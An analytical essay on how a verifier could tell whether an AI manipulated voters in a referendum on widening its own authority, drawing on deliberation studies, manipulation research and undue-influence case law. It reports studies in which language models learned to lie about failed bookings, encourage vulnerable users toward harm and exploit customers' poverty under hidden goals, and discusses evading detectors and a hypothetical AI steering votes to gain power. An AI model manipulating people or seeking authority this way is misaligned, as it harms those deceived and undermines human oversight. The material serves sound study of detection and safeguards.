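An AI that takes part in public discussion could affect both how well people reason and what they reason about. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran the first large test and published it in 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Their system, the Habermas Machine, took written opinions on a political question from members of a small group. It drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and presented the one with the most predicted support. Members criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

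The research involved 5,734 people in Britain. People preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Groups were often less divided afterwards. Successful statements included minority criticisms instead of only restating the majority's view.

Flechtner argues that these results have two possible explanations. Participants may have understood one another's reasons and found common ground, or the AI may have found wording that everyone could accept. Participants responded to the AI's drafts and did not debate one another directly, and their approval of a draft fits either explanation. The Deliberative Reason Index might help distinguish the two, because it would show whether participants' preferences had become more consistent with their considerations.

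In this trial, the AI had no stake in the answers. An AI seeking wider authority could use the same method to find wording for its proposal that most people would sign, and use their criticisms to revise it.

More recent work has tested whether AI agents can deliberate among themselves. Flechtner's study used 1,980 runs with five agents each, covering 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and 11 configurations of models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. When researchers instructed the agents to follow the norms of good deliberation, their Deliberative Reason Index rose by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies, although the quality of their speeches was almost human.

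The agents also began with much less variety of opinion than people. Flechtner's measure of variety, the average distance between participants' survey answers, was about 6.5 for the agents and 18.8 for people. Groups that mixed models from different companies reached about 9.5. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, which removed most of the randomness from the models' answers. A verifier could not safely replace 500 voters with 500 simulated ones.

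### Good reasoning from selected considerations

Good deliberation does not guarantee independent judgment, or vice versa. A jury that heard only the prosecution could reason flawlessly and still convict an innocent man. Its verdict would not be independent, because one side had chosen everything it heard. A voter who opposes the AI because he dislikes the sound of its voice has reasoned badly, even though nobody steered him to that view.

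None of the three instruments measures independence directly. When the porter swapped two policies, the index rose by 0.8, and it would have risen by the same amount if the AI had talked him into the swap. If the AI persuaded the porter and the teacher to copy all of the nurse's rankings, every correlation would be 1 and the group would get a perfect score.

Niemeyer and colleagues accept that people could raise their score by unconsciously adopting a framework from experts. They think this is unlikely because the framework would have to be very comprehensive and persuasive to win over people with diverse perspectives, and because forums normally hear from advocates on several sides. They also found no sign that it explained their own results. Their argument is reasonable for a few human experts speaking over a weekend, but much less reassuring for a superintelligent AI that has advised everyone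 for ten years.

Another weak point is that the index depends on a complete list of considerations, as *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) notes. Researchers usually draw the list from public debate, so if the AI had kept the stopped benefits out of the news, the survey might not mention them. The nurse's answers could then look consistent because nobody had asked her about the fact that would have changed her mind.

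People can learn from the AI and still judge independently. Niemeyer and colleagues see nothing wrong with people accepting an expert's framework after reflection, and rejecting every fact the AI supplied would not make a voter freer. The verifier needs to know whether people could have encountered other considerations and weighed them fairly.

### Possible tests of independence

One sign of independent judgment is that people's reasons, and the sources of those reasons, vary. A verifier could ask supporters to list their reasons and where they first came across each one. If most gave the same few reasons and had heard all of them from the AI, their agreement would count for less, as it does among judges who share a source of error. But people may also give the same reason because they had the same experience, such as waiting in a shorter queue. It would be more suspicious if people whose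 local queues had grown longer also praised the AI for shortening them.

Variety of opinion is easy to fake. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave AI agents different personas based on real citizens' answers, and the variety of their opinions rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. An AI could likewise give each voter a different reason to support it, and a verifier would find plenty of variety even though every reason came from the AI.

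A second approach is to compare the judgments people form with and without the AI's help. The verifier could randomly assign 1,000 voters to prepare for the vote either with their usual AI adviser or with a library, human experts and other citizens. If those who prepared without the AI raised many more objections, the adviser was probably narrowing what people considered. Similar answers would be weaker evidence that people's judgment is independent, since both groups have lived with the AI for ten years.

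The verifier could also ask supporters to make the best case against their own view. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a version of this called the ideological Turing test, in which people write as if they held the opposing view and judges try to spot the impostors. Here, opponents of the AI would judge whether a supporter's essay could pass as one of their own, and whether the supporter had a serious answer to its arguments. The nurse would probably fail because she could not mention benefits she had never heard about.

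Many people would fail such a test without having been manipulated, so the verifier would need a baseline. Suppose the same voters could make a convincing opposing case 50 per cent of the time on school holidays, 45 per cent on road charges, and only 15 per cent on the AI's authority. Laziness would not easily explain the much lower score on the one subject in which the AI had a stake, although voters might also find that subject harder. A capable manipulator could prepare people for the test by teaching them the opposing arguments along with persuasive but misleading replies. Opponents could challenge those replies only if they knew what was wrong with them.

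### When manipulation damages reasoning

The strongest argument for measuring deliberative quality is that many familiar forms of manipulation work by making people reason worse. Fear can fix people's attention on a single danger, and a false deadline can stop them from asking questions. Preferences formed this way may fit poorly with people's other beliefs, and the Deliberative Reason Index could detect the mismatch.

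Something like this happened in Queensland, Australia, in a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through a protected rainforest. Niemeyer and colleagues report that environmental and development interests had both made misleading claims about it. The 12 members of a citizens' jury began with fairly similar views on the considerations but disagreed about what to do, and their score was −0.07. After four days of deliberation, their score was 0.49 and their preferences had moved closer together, in line with their views. Twelve people are too few to establish that the misleading claims caused the low score, but the pattern is what one would expect if slogans had led people to preferences that didn't fit the rest of their views.

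In the referendum case, a verifier could add this index to the experiment on tired and rested night-shift workers. A score of 0.2 among tired workers and 0.45 among rested ones would support the suspicion that the timing had impaired the tired workers' judgment. Indifference or a complicated question can also produce a low score, but those causes should affect both groups about equally.

An AI that knew about these measures would have to avoid methods that left people confused or inconsistent, which would rule out some of the easiest ways to win a vote. It could still manipulate people by choosing which true facts they heard. The Queensland jury suggests that deliberation could also help undo manipulation. If misleading claims had pulled the 12 jurors' preferences out of line with their considerations, four days of discussion largely corrected this. A verifier could arrange similar discussions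 before the referendum without first proving that anyone had misled the voters.

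## Evidence about the AI's aims and methods

If the verifier knew why the AI raised the referendum at the end of the nurse's shift, it would need to infer less from her opinions. Several possible definitions of manipulation also depend on the AI's reason, including those based on Klenk's clause about indifference, some of the trickery accounts and perhaps the European ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques.

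### Incentives to change people

Ordinary training can reward an AI for changing people. Suppose developers train a hospital AI on patients' ratings. It can raise the ratings by shortening the queue or by convincing patients that a six-hour wait is normal. Training strengthens behaviour that precedes high ratings, so the AI might learn the second method even though nobody asked for it. If the developers scored it on measured waiting times instead, it would gain nothing by lowering patients' expectations.

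*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a slower process called preference laundering. A system that learns each user's preferences might gradually shift them in a commercially or politically valuable direction while still appearing to serve the user. In the model of changing rewards, Bob's AI did much the same by maximising his approval.

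Even an honest AI might want public support, so a verifier would need to know whether training had rewarded the AI specifically for changing people. The developers' records could show this. If training had scored the AI on voters' approval, manipulation would be more likely but not proven, since the AI could also win approval by providing good hospitals.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that language models can learn to manipulate users from user ratings alone. They took small safety-trained models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained them further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

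In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. They tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users confided that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. The model learned to encourage them, because these users rated encouragement highly.

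The researchers then made the second setting more realistic by having only 2 per cent of users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2 per cent from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while advising everyone else properly. It did so even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

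Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Scores for flattery and toxic language often barely moved, and when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved some test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. In the booking setting, using another AI to remove bad conversations from the training data stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

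The main weakness of this evidence is that it involved no real users. Some settings were also artificial. In one, users who made a harmful choice went on to have a good experience and rated the model more highly. Williams and colleagues cite a separate 2024 study in which models learned to mislead human raters in lower-stakes tasks. Together, these results make it credible that training on feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't show how common it is in real products.

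Many of the trials described earlier would also miss targeted manipulation. Suppose the AI raised support by 20 percentage points among the most suggestible 2 per cent of voters and left everyone else alone. Average support would rise by 0.4 points, and a trial would need about 88,000 people in each group to detect it, by the earlier formula. If the verifier knew which voters the AI had chosen, a trial of those voters would need only about 35 people in each group. Training records might help identify them by showing which kinds of user had given the AI its highest scores.

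### Hidden goals in newer models

More recent studies have looked at aims that come from instructions. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. In one example, an airline passenger who was short of money was choosing between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When the company secretly instructed it to promote the voucher, it cited the passenger's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

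The researchers first recorded which of two options a model recommended when it had no goal, then told it to promote the other. They also paired messages such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" with messages stating the opposite. If a hidden goal increased how often the model used customers' finances as leverage, and increased it more for poor customers than for comfortable ones, the model was targeting customers for their poverty.

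Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or lack of money to do it. In the nine openly available models, the goal raised exploitation of financial strain by 10.4 percentage points more than in the matched messages. The newest GPT model in the study almost never promoted the goal, so this behaviour does not seem inevitable.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether someone who saw only the conversation could detect what had happened. They trained small language models to tell whether a sales push exploited the customer's situation and, as a separate task, whether the push came from an instruction, since models sometimes promote an option without one. Each score below is the percentage chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

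| How the assistant behaved | Detecting exploitation | Detecting a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Pursued the goal openly (open models) | 88.6 | 94.9 |
| Hid the goal behind neutral advice (open models) | 89.4 | 61.2 |
| Hid the goal behind neutral advice (commercial models) | 90.1 | 53.3 |
| Wrote like a caring friend (open models) | 86.5 | 88.3 |
| Gave only plain facts (open models) | 90.6 | 48.0 |

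The detectors' training examples included only openly pursued goals. Adding examples of hidden goals raised the score of 53.3 to 84.3. Even so, the method was easier to detect than the aim behind it. A clause that banned exploiting people's known weaknesses would therefore be easier to enforce than one that required proof of a hidden purpose. The row for plain facts is the closest to the nurse's case, because her adviser also told her only facts.

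These were single replies to invented customers, and the study did not measure whether anyone would have followed the advice. *CogManip* (2026) found a related pattern in longer conversations. When researchers instructed a model to steer the user towards an outcome, it tended to choose covert emotional tactics over more explicit ones.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies register their assistants' commercial goals for auditors to look up. The agreement could also require companies to register every instruction given to the AI. A register would not record aims the AI had acquired in training, or influence from outsiders. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information. A verifier who caught the AI repeating a false claim about the referendum would still have to find out whether someone had planted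 it.

### What behavioural tests can predict

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that testing an AI in a few situations can show whether it is generally manipulative. The study tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In one setting, a model sold products to a buyer who asked factual questions. In another, it argued the false side of a claim before a jury of AIs.

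For each of the first five settings, the researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated when their instructions permitted it. If manipulativeness were a stable trait, the rankings should have been similar. The average correlation between them was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales.

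With only six models, each correlation is imprecise, and a modest relationship is still possible. The measures also differed between settings, from shifts in jurors' beliefs to misleading answers about a product. Still, the result is a good reason not to conclude that an AI is free of political manipulation from its honesty in selling used cars. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 almost never obeyed a hidden instruction to keep certain emails from its user, but it ranked in the middle for manipulation in sales and debate.

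The study also suggests testing models when the truth is inconvenient. In settings where models could distort facts, they manipulated most in such cases, for instance when the product had a known defect. An adviser with good hospital figures to report may have little need to mislead anyone, so a verifier would learn more by testing it with figures showing that queues had doubled.

Zaman and colleagues make no claims about the models' intentions and did not measure whether the models knew they were being tested. Counts of manipulative cues, like those of Akbulut and colleagues, also describe behaviour without establishing its purpose. A verifier could learn more about purpose by varying what the AI stands to gain. For example, it could give copies of the AI the same tired voters and the same kinds of facts, but tell only half of the copies that the referendum concerns the authority of a human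 agency. If only the copies with a stake in the result waited until the end of the night shift, their own interest would be the most likely explanation.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while it produces a reply. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) explains that a linear probe, a simple statistical test, shows what information is present in these numbers. *AdaptiveK* (2025) lists truthfulness, political ideology and sentiment among the concepts that researchers have found as consistent patterns, called directions, in the numbers. Altering the sentiment pattern also changed whether the model's output was positive or negative.

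These results do not yet show what an AI believes about a listener or wants from her. A probe might show that the AI had registered the nurse's tiredness when it mentioned the vote, but an honest adviser might register it too, and keep the conversation short for her sake. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) is named for the problem that information someone can read inside a model need not drive its behaviour. To test whether it does, a verifier would have to alter the AI's internal pattern for tiredness and see whether the AI still brought up the vote.

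Intent is harder for a probe to detect, because probes learn from labelled examples and researchers would need cases in which they already knew what the AI intended. Models given hidden instructions to sell a product could provide some of these cases. But a probe trained on them could miss an aim that an AI learned in training, because such an aim might be represented differently inside the model from one it read in its instructions.

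A model's written reasoning has also become less reliable evidence of its aims, because training can teach the model to justify whatever earned it high scores.

### Setting one AI to catch another

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued in online discussions that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. The clearest case is an attacker who generates thousands of messages and sends the one most likely to mislead the target. To choose it, the attacker must predict each message's effect. A defender who was equally good at predicting this could foresee the effect of the chosen message. If the message invited a false conclusion, the defender could explain the mistake before the person made it.

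Christiano would judge a message by how far it leads someone away from the conclusion they would reach through idealised deliberation (careful reflection under good conditions), not by whether the sender seemed malicious. Suppose a defending AI is estimating that conclusion for the nurse, who now rates the proposal at 70 out of 100. If its information shows that the message she read typically adds 20 points for bad reasons, it can lower its estimate to about 50. An attacker with no more information than the defender could not predict which way a message would move this estimate.

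This protects the defender's estimate but not the referendum, which counts the vote the nurse casts. The defender would have to warn her before she votes, and the experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that general warnings may do little. A specific warning, such as "It has not mentioned the 9,000 people whose benefits it stopped", might do better.

Wei Dai asked how the defender could recognise an attack that looked like an ordinary conversation about morality. The attacker might lead someone to a false philosophical conclusion that neither the person nor the defender could identify as false. Christiano accepted that nobody has defined the idealised process, and that deliberation is probably something people do together. A defender might then see that a remark favours one conclusion but not know whether this is suspicious, because it has not seen the remarks the attacker considered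 and rejected. Christiano replied that the errors would accumulate, and that after several such remarks the defender would notice that they kept favouring the same conclusion.

The experiments on sales assistants partly support the equal-sophistication argument. Jiang and colleagues' detectors were far smaller than the models they judged, yet they identified exploitative replies with 79 per cent accuracy. Larger models without special training reached at most 62 per cent. Recognising a familiar trick may therefore take less sophistication than inventing it. But when the researchers left one kind of vulnerability out of the training, the detection score was 73, compared with 84 for detectors trained on the same number of examples covering every kind. A superintelligent AI could invent tricks that no detector had been trained on, and predicting their effects might require a defender that is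 also superintelligent.

### Asking the AI what it knows

The AI that chose the message may know better than anyone what effect the message will have. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train an AI to report such knowledge honestly. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and can predict what the security camera will show, including when a thief has tampered with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. People want the AI to tell them whether the diamond is really safe.

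People can train the AI only on cases where they know the right answer. On those cases, an AI that reports what it knows would do as well as one that reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when something has fooled the person, which is when the answer matters. Christiano and colleagues found possible failures in each of the simpler training methods they considered.

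They do not require honest answers to every question. The most important question is why people appear to be safe and living normal lives, and the AI must not give the ordinary explanation if it is false. For example, if someone says that Paris is the capital of France, the ordinary explanation is that she learned it at school. That explanation would be false if tiny machines were controlling her neurons to make her say it. The AI would not have to describe the machines, which people might not understand anyway. It could even say that her answer "just happened by chance", because this would be enough to show that something was wrong.

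Vague answers are less acceptable when someone changes a person's values by talking to her. Her brain works normally, and nothing that happens need look unusual. If humans cannot understand the method, an AI could attribute the result to chance without clearly lying by this standard, so people could not tell a clever plan from random noise. Christiano and colleagues therefore do not expect an AI to answer questions about subtle manipulation, and would not ask it about manipulation at all.

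They rely instead on manipulation being rare unless somebody deliberately arranges it. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world picks a ten-second advertisement, and five years later a viewer devotes himself to making paperclips. Beforehand, the viewer would not have cared which of many advertisements he saw. In almost all futures where he saw a different one, he would consider a life of making paperclips a bad outcome. His decision to make paperclips is suspect because it depends on a detail that seemed not to matter, and he can see this without understanding how the advertisement worked.

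The same test would work for the referendum. Suppose an AI could honestly predict the results of 100 campaigns that voters considered equally acceptable in advance, and that differed only in details such as the hour when advisers raised the subject. If support ended near 48 per cent in 97 of them and at 70 per cent in the one the AI chose, its choice of details would need explaining. If the higher support came from shorter hospital queues, it should appear in nearly all the campaigns.

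Christiano and colleagues call this their best current guess and raise several difficulties themselves. An honest AI might be unable to answer questions about campaigns that never happened, and it might be less capable than the manipulator. An unusual result may also be the healthy one, as sanity would be if most possible atmospheres slowly drove people mad. They would handle such cases by giving extra weight to conditions like those in which humans have always lived, but humans have never lived under a superintelligent AI. The test would also miss any manipulation shared by all 100 campaigns, such as ten years of misplaced trust.

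Another objection is that there may be no single judgement people would reach if they knew all the facts, because the order and manner in which they learn the facts can change their conclusion. Christiano replies that the AI needs only to avoid unambiguously bad answers, so an answer that people could defend after a fair presentation of the facts is good enough. This standard may be enough to keep people alive and well, but it helps a verifier less with the referendum, where informed voters could reasonably choose either side and the order of the facts might decide which side wins.

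## How courts infer undue influence

Judges cannot see inside anyone's mind, but for more than two centuries English courts have used the doctrine of undue influence to cancel gifts and contracts that a person agreed to willingly but did not decide on freely. Judges still quote Lord Eldon, who said in 1807 that a court should look at how the person's intention "was produced". Most cases involve someone who trusted the other party, such as a patient who gave money to her doctor. The court can cancel such a gift even if she made it gladly.

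### Miss Allcard's railway stock

The most influential case is *Allcard v Skinner* (Allen 2022). In 1868 a London vicar introduced Miss Allcard, who was 26, to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood. Her wealthy father died the same year and left her a fortune. She joined in 1870 and later took a vow of poverty and accepted a rule of obedience. From 1871 she gave large sums of money and railway stock to Miss Skinner, the head of the sisterhood. Her vow did not require this, because she could have given the property to the poor instead. Another rule barred her from seeking outside advice without Miss Skinner's consent. When she said several times that she wanted to leave, Miss Skinner told her she was bound for life. She left in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic, and in 1885 she sued for the value of her gifts, £10,171.

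The first judge ruled against her. She had known the rules when she joined, and her brother, a barrister, had advised her. The Spectator reported evidence that she was "unusually intelligent".

Miss Allcard appealed over two gifts of railway stock made in 1874. The Court of Appeal found that nobody had pressed her to join the sisterhood or to give, and that Miss Skinner had not used the gifts for personal gain. It nevertheless presumed undue influence because of the religious relationship between the two women. Miss Skinner could not rebut the presumption, largely because Miss Allcard had lacked independent advice. Lord Justice Bowen also thought that the first judge should have focused on Miss Allcard's condition when she made each gift, because by then she could not freely consult anyone outside the sisterhood.

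She still lost, because she waited six years after leaving to sue. Lawyers call such unreasonable delay laches, while acquiescence means that someone who could object accepts the situation. Miss Skinner's lawyers argued that Miss Allcard had been free of the sisterhood's influence since 1879, and that much of the money had gone, with her approval, to the charitable work she had joined to support.

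Allen warns that many people in Victorian England suspected sisterhoods of preying on rich men's daughters, so Miss Skinner was unlikely to get an easy hearing. A court that presumed influence by an AI might likewise be acting partly out of dislike for AIs.

### When the stronger party has to explain

The leading modern judgment is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which lawyers know as *Etridge (No 2)*. It decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or those of his business, and later said that he had unduly influenced her. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the judges supported, began with the ordinary rule that whoever alleges a wrong must prove it. A claimant can usually do this with two facts, unless the other side produces satisfactory evidence to the contrary:

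- She placed trust and confidence in the other party, or the other party had gained ascendancy over her.
- The transaction calls for explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not readily account for it.

Once she has shown both, a court may infer undue influence unless the other party gives a satisfactory explanation. Lawyers call this the presumption of undue influence. In an 1881 case that Lord Nicholls cites, a father short of money had persuaded his children to take on his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure, but the children won because they were still under their father's control and knew little about business, and he never came to court to explain himself.

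In some relationships, including doctor and patient or solicitor and client, the claimant does not have to prove influence. Courts presume that the doctor or solicitor had it, but not that they abused it, so the claimant must still show that the transaction calls for explanation. Without this second requirement, Lord Nicholls observed, a child who gave a parent a Christmas present would raise a presumption of undue influence. The worse the transaction is for the weaker party, the more convincing the explanation has to be. A wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not normally call for explanation, since a family often lives on the income from the business.

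English judges describe the doctrine's purpose in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence means someone has misused their influence. But in *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), Sir Martin Nourse complained of continuing misconceptions about the doctrine and quoted a judge in Miss Allcard's case, who had said that wrongdoing by the recipient is not why courts intervene. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* summarises a later appeal in which the recipient of a gift stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing, but lost because the rule was based on public policy.

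If a court can cancel a gift without finding wrongdoing, a successful claim of undue influence would justify holding the referendum again but would not show that the AI had broken the non-manipulation term. Drafters who wanted to penalise the AI would need better evidence than the presumption provides.

### What an independent adviser must do

The stronger party most often rebuts the presumption by showing that the weaker party had independent advice. In the guarantee cases this usually comes from a solicitor, and the House of Lords set out the minimum he should do. He must meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and avoid technical language. He must explain what the documents are and that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, and go through the size of the debt, the terms of the loan and what else the couple own. He must tell her that the decision is hers alone, then ask whether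 she wants to go ahead or have him negotiate better terms. The bank must send him the financial information he needs, and if it refuses, he should not confirm to the bank that he has advised her.

The solicitor does not have to approve of the transaction. If he thinks it unwise, he tells his client so, and she may sign anyway. He should refuse to act only if she is obviously being seriously wronged.

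The solicitor does not have to certify that his client is free of her husband's influence. The Court of Appeal had wanted solicitors to satisfy themselves of this, but Lord Nicholls rejected the idea. The questions would outrage many wives, solicitors have neither the training nor the information to judge the answers, and the enquiry would be expensive and probably inconclusive. A verifier would learn little by asking voters whether the AI had manipulated them, for much the same reasons.

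So banks take precautions instead of investigating. A bank has to follow the procedure whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, even if nothing looks suspicious, because the aim is to make abuse less likely. The threshold for taking precautions is therefore much lower than for presuming undue influence. The courts have continued to develop these rules, and *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) lists a Supreme Court decision of June 2025 among the leading authorities.

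The procedure has obvious weaknesses. Lawyers for the wives called it a charade, and Lord Nicholls found the poor quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the cases. He still allowed the same solicitor to act for both husband and wife, mainly to save money, if there was no conflict of interest. He also accepted that someone can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under another person's influence, so advice that corrects a misunderstanding may leave the influence in place.

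### The sleepless teacher

American courts have paid more attention to the methods of persuasion. In the California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a schoolteacher resigned the day after the police arrested him on charges of homosexual activity, then a crime. He said he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the school superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. They told him they had his interests at heart and there was no time to consult a lawyer. They also said the district would dismiss him and publicise the case if he did not resign at once. A court dismissed the criminal charges the next month, but the district would not take him back.

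The judges described undue influence as persuasion that overcomes the will without convincing the judgment. It involves excessive pressure on a susceptible person and does not require a relationship of trust. They listed seven signs of excessive pressure and said that several usually occur together. The nurse's conversation with her AI adviser shows only two of them.

| Sign of excessive pressure | The teacher | The nurse |
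|---|---|---|
| Unusual or inappropriate time | Yes, just after his arrest | Yes, at the end of a night shift |
| Unusual place | Yes, his apartment | No |
| Demand to finish at once | Yes | No |
| Emphasis on the dangers of delay | Yes, dismissal and publicity | No |
| Several persuaders against one person | Yes, two officials | No |
| No outside adviser present | Yes | Yes |
| Claims that there is no time for advice | Yes | No |

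The court decided only that the teacher was entitled to a trial on whether he had acted under undue influence. It was anxious not to help people escape from ordinary bad bargains, such as a dress bought on impulse from a charming saleswoman.

One of the older cases it discussed fits the nurse's situation better than the list does. Within days of a man's funeral, four of his relatives persuaded his pregnant widow to sign over her interest in his estate to his children from an earlier marriage. The signing could have waited for weeks. The judges reasoned that, unless the relatives could offer another explanation, they had probably chosen that time because of the widow's state of mind. A verifier could apply the same reasoning to the nurse's postal vote, which could have waited until she had slept. The AI would have to explain the timing, so the verifier would not need to read its plans.

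California has since written a broader test into its law on the abuse of elderly and dependent adults. Courts must consider four things:

- how vulnerable the victim was, for instance through illness, distress, isolation or dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known it
- the influencer's apparent authority, for instance as a carer, a doctor, a spiritual adviser or an expert
- the tactics used, including haste, secrecy, affection, and control over information or sleep
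- the fairness of the result, including how far it departs from what the victim previously intended

An unfair result is not enough by itself to prove undue influence. This list suits an AI adviser better than the seven signs because it covers quiet methods and dependence built up over years. Withholding the news about the stopped benefits would probably count as control over information. But the last item would involve the court in the referendum debate, because the court would have to say whether giving the AI wider authority was a fair outcome.

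### Wills

English courts have traditionally been much less ready to infer undue influence over a will. The challenger has no presumption to rely on and must prove that someone actually overpowered the dead person's wishes, for example by coercion, which Allen notes is hard to do. The California Court of Appeal paraphrases an 1868 will case in which the judge told the jury that a person may be led but not driven. Relatives and carers often hope for a legacy and may say so, and a court that treated every such conversation as suspicious would overturn many ordinary wills.

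A vote resembles a will in that voters owe nobody an explanation, and everyone expects people with a stake in the result to try to persuade them. Under the rule for wills, the nurse's case would probably not count as undue influence, because the AI persuaded her without coercing her. The rule for lifetime gifts is probably the better model. A person who makes a will keeps her property until she dies and can change the will before then, whereas authority given to the AI would take effect immediately and might be hard to take back.

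### Claims of mind control

Courts have been far less comfortable with claims that depend on a psychological theory of how someone lost the ability to choose. The claimants in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (Supreme Court of California, 1988) were two former members of the Unification Church, a religious movement led by Sun Myung Moon. One of them, David Molko, was a 27-year-old law graduate when two recruiters approached him at a San Francisco bus stop in January 1979 and invited him to dinner. They said they had no religious connection. He went on to a rural camp, where exercise, lectures and group discussions filled each day and a member accompanied him everywhere. On the twelfth day someone told him which organisation he was with. He was angry but stayed, and after several more weeks of training he gave the church $6,000.

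Molko later sued for fraud and for the return of his gift. The church replied that he had known the truth before he joined. Molko said that by then its methods had left him unable to refuse. A lower court sided with the church, partly because his expert witnesses contradicted what he and the other claimant had said. The American Psychological Association's *Molko* brief argued that scientists did not accept the theory of coercive persuasion behind his claim, though the association later withdrew it.

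The Supreme Court called brainwashing a controversial concept and did not decide whether it had happened to Molko, but it ruled that his claims for fraud and restitution could go to trial. The Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* reports a six-to-one vote and quotes Justice Mosk's reasoning that the church could be sued for deceiving people into submitting to coercive persuasion without their knowledge. The nurse could not rely on this reasoning, which depends on the recruiters' lie, because her adviser told her nothing false.

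Molko's change of heart is also hard to interpret. He left the church only after "deprogrammers" hired by his parents abducted him and spent three days in a motel trying to change his mind. If his belief in the church was suspect because of how he acquired it, so was his belief that the church had brainwashed him. A verifier would face the same difficulty with a voter who renounced the AI after a week with its opponents.

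Later claims based on brainwashing fared worse. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*, a jury awarded $32.5 million to a young woman and her mother who said that the Hare Krishna movement had brainwashed the daughter. The trial judge cut the award to $9.7 million, and an appeal court rejected the brainwashing claim. In *United States v. Fishman* (1990), a man charged with mail fraud wanted to plead insanity, claiming that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. The federal district court allowed a forensic expert to testify about the defendant's state of mind but excluded testimony about coercive persuasion by cults, because scientists did not generally accept the theory.

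Requiring scientific theories to be generally accepted protects defendants from those that are fashionable but unsound. It would also protect an AI that invented a new method of manipulation, since no scientific community could have accepted a theory of a method that nobody had studied. Undue influence avoids this problem. Miss Allcard had to show who had trusted whom, what had been transferred and whether she had been able to consult anyone else, but she did not need a theory of how religious obedience affects the mind.

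### Presuming influence in the referendum

A court could apply the same approach to the vote on widening the AI's authority. Trust would be easy to establish, because the AI treats people in hospital and advises them every day, much as a doctor does. The court would then ask whether the proposal called for explanation. Letting the AI manage school buses as well as hospitals probably would not, since people who like their hospitals have an ordinary motive to support it. Giving the AI permanent control of the courts would call for explanation, and in that case the AI would have to produce its records and show how people had come to support the change.

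The presumption has two advantages for a verifier. It does not require access to the mind of the voter or the AI, and it makes the party that holds the records explain what happened. An AI that destroyed its logs might win under the ordinary rule for lack of evidence, but under the presumption it would be in the same position as the father who never came to court.

However, the presumption is weaker than it seems once the AI produces evidence. Suppose that after hearing all the evidence, the court thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that undue influence produced the result. That leaves a 55 per cent chance that voters decided freely, so the AI wins on the balance of probabilities, whichever side has the burden of proof. The AI would lose if drafters required it to show at least a 75 per cent chance that voters decided freely, but they would need to consider how often an honest AI could meet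 that standard. A superintelligent AI might also be very good at explaining itself, and the presumption gives it a reason to do so.

A more basic objection is that humans and a superintelligent AI would always be unequal, so every decision in the AI's favour would look suspect. Patients and doctors are always unequal too, but courts ask for an explanation only when a transaction is unusual. The agreement could list the decisions that require an explanation, such as those that widen the AI's authority, prolong the agreement or weaken inspections, and exempt the rest. But the presumption might still be too hard to rebut. Claimants won all six religious cases that Allen counts in Australia since 2000. In one, a woman gave a Hare Krishna community her family home, worth $87,000, even though its leaders had told her that the gift was too large. The court found undue influence without any sign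 that they had exploited her. An AI that advised people to vote against its own expansion could lose in the same way. Such a mistake would harm the AI much less if it led only to a second vote, after a period of independent advice, than if the court imposed a penalty.

The doctrine would also guard against manipulation in only one direction. A political party that frightened voters into rejecting the AI would face no presumption, because voters had not placed their trust in the party or given it anything. Over many votes, this could hold the AI's authority below the level people would freely choose. Humans might reasonably accept that bias for the sake of safety, though the AI would have reason to object when it signed.

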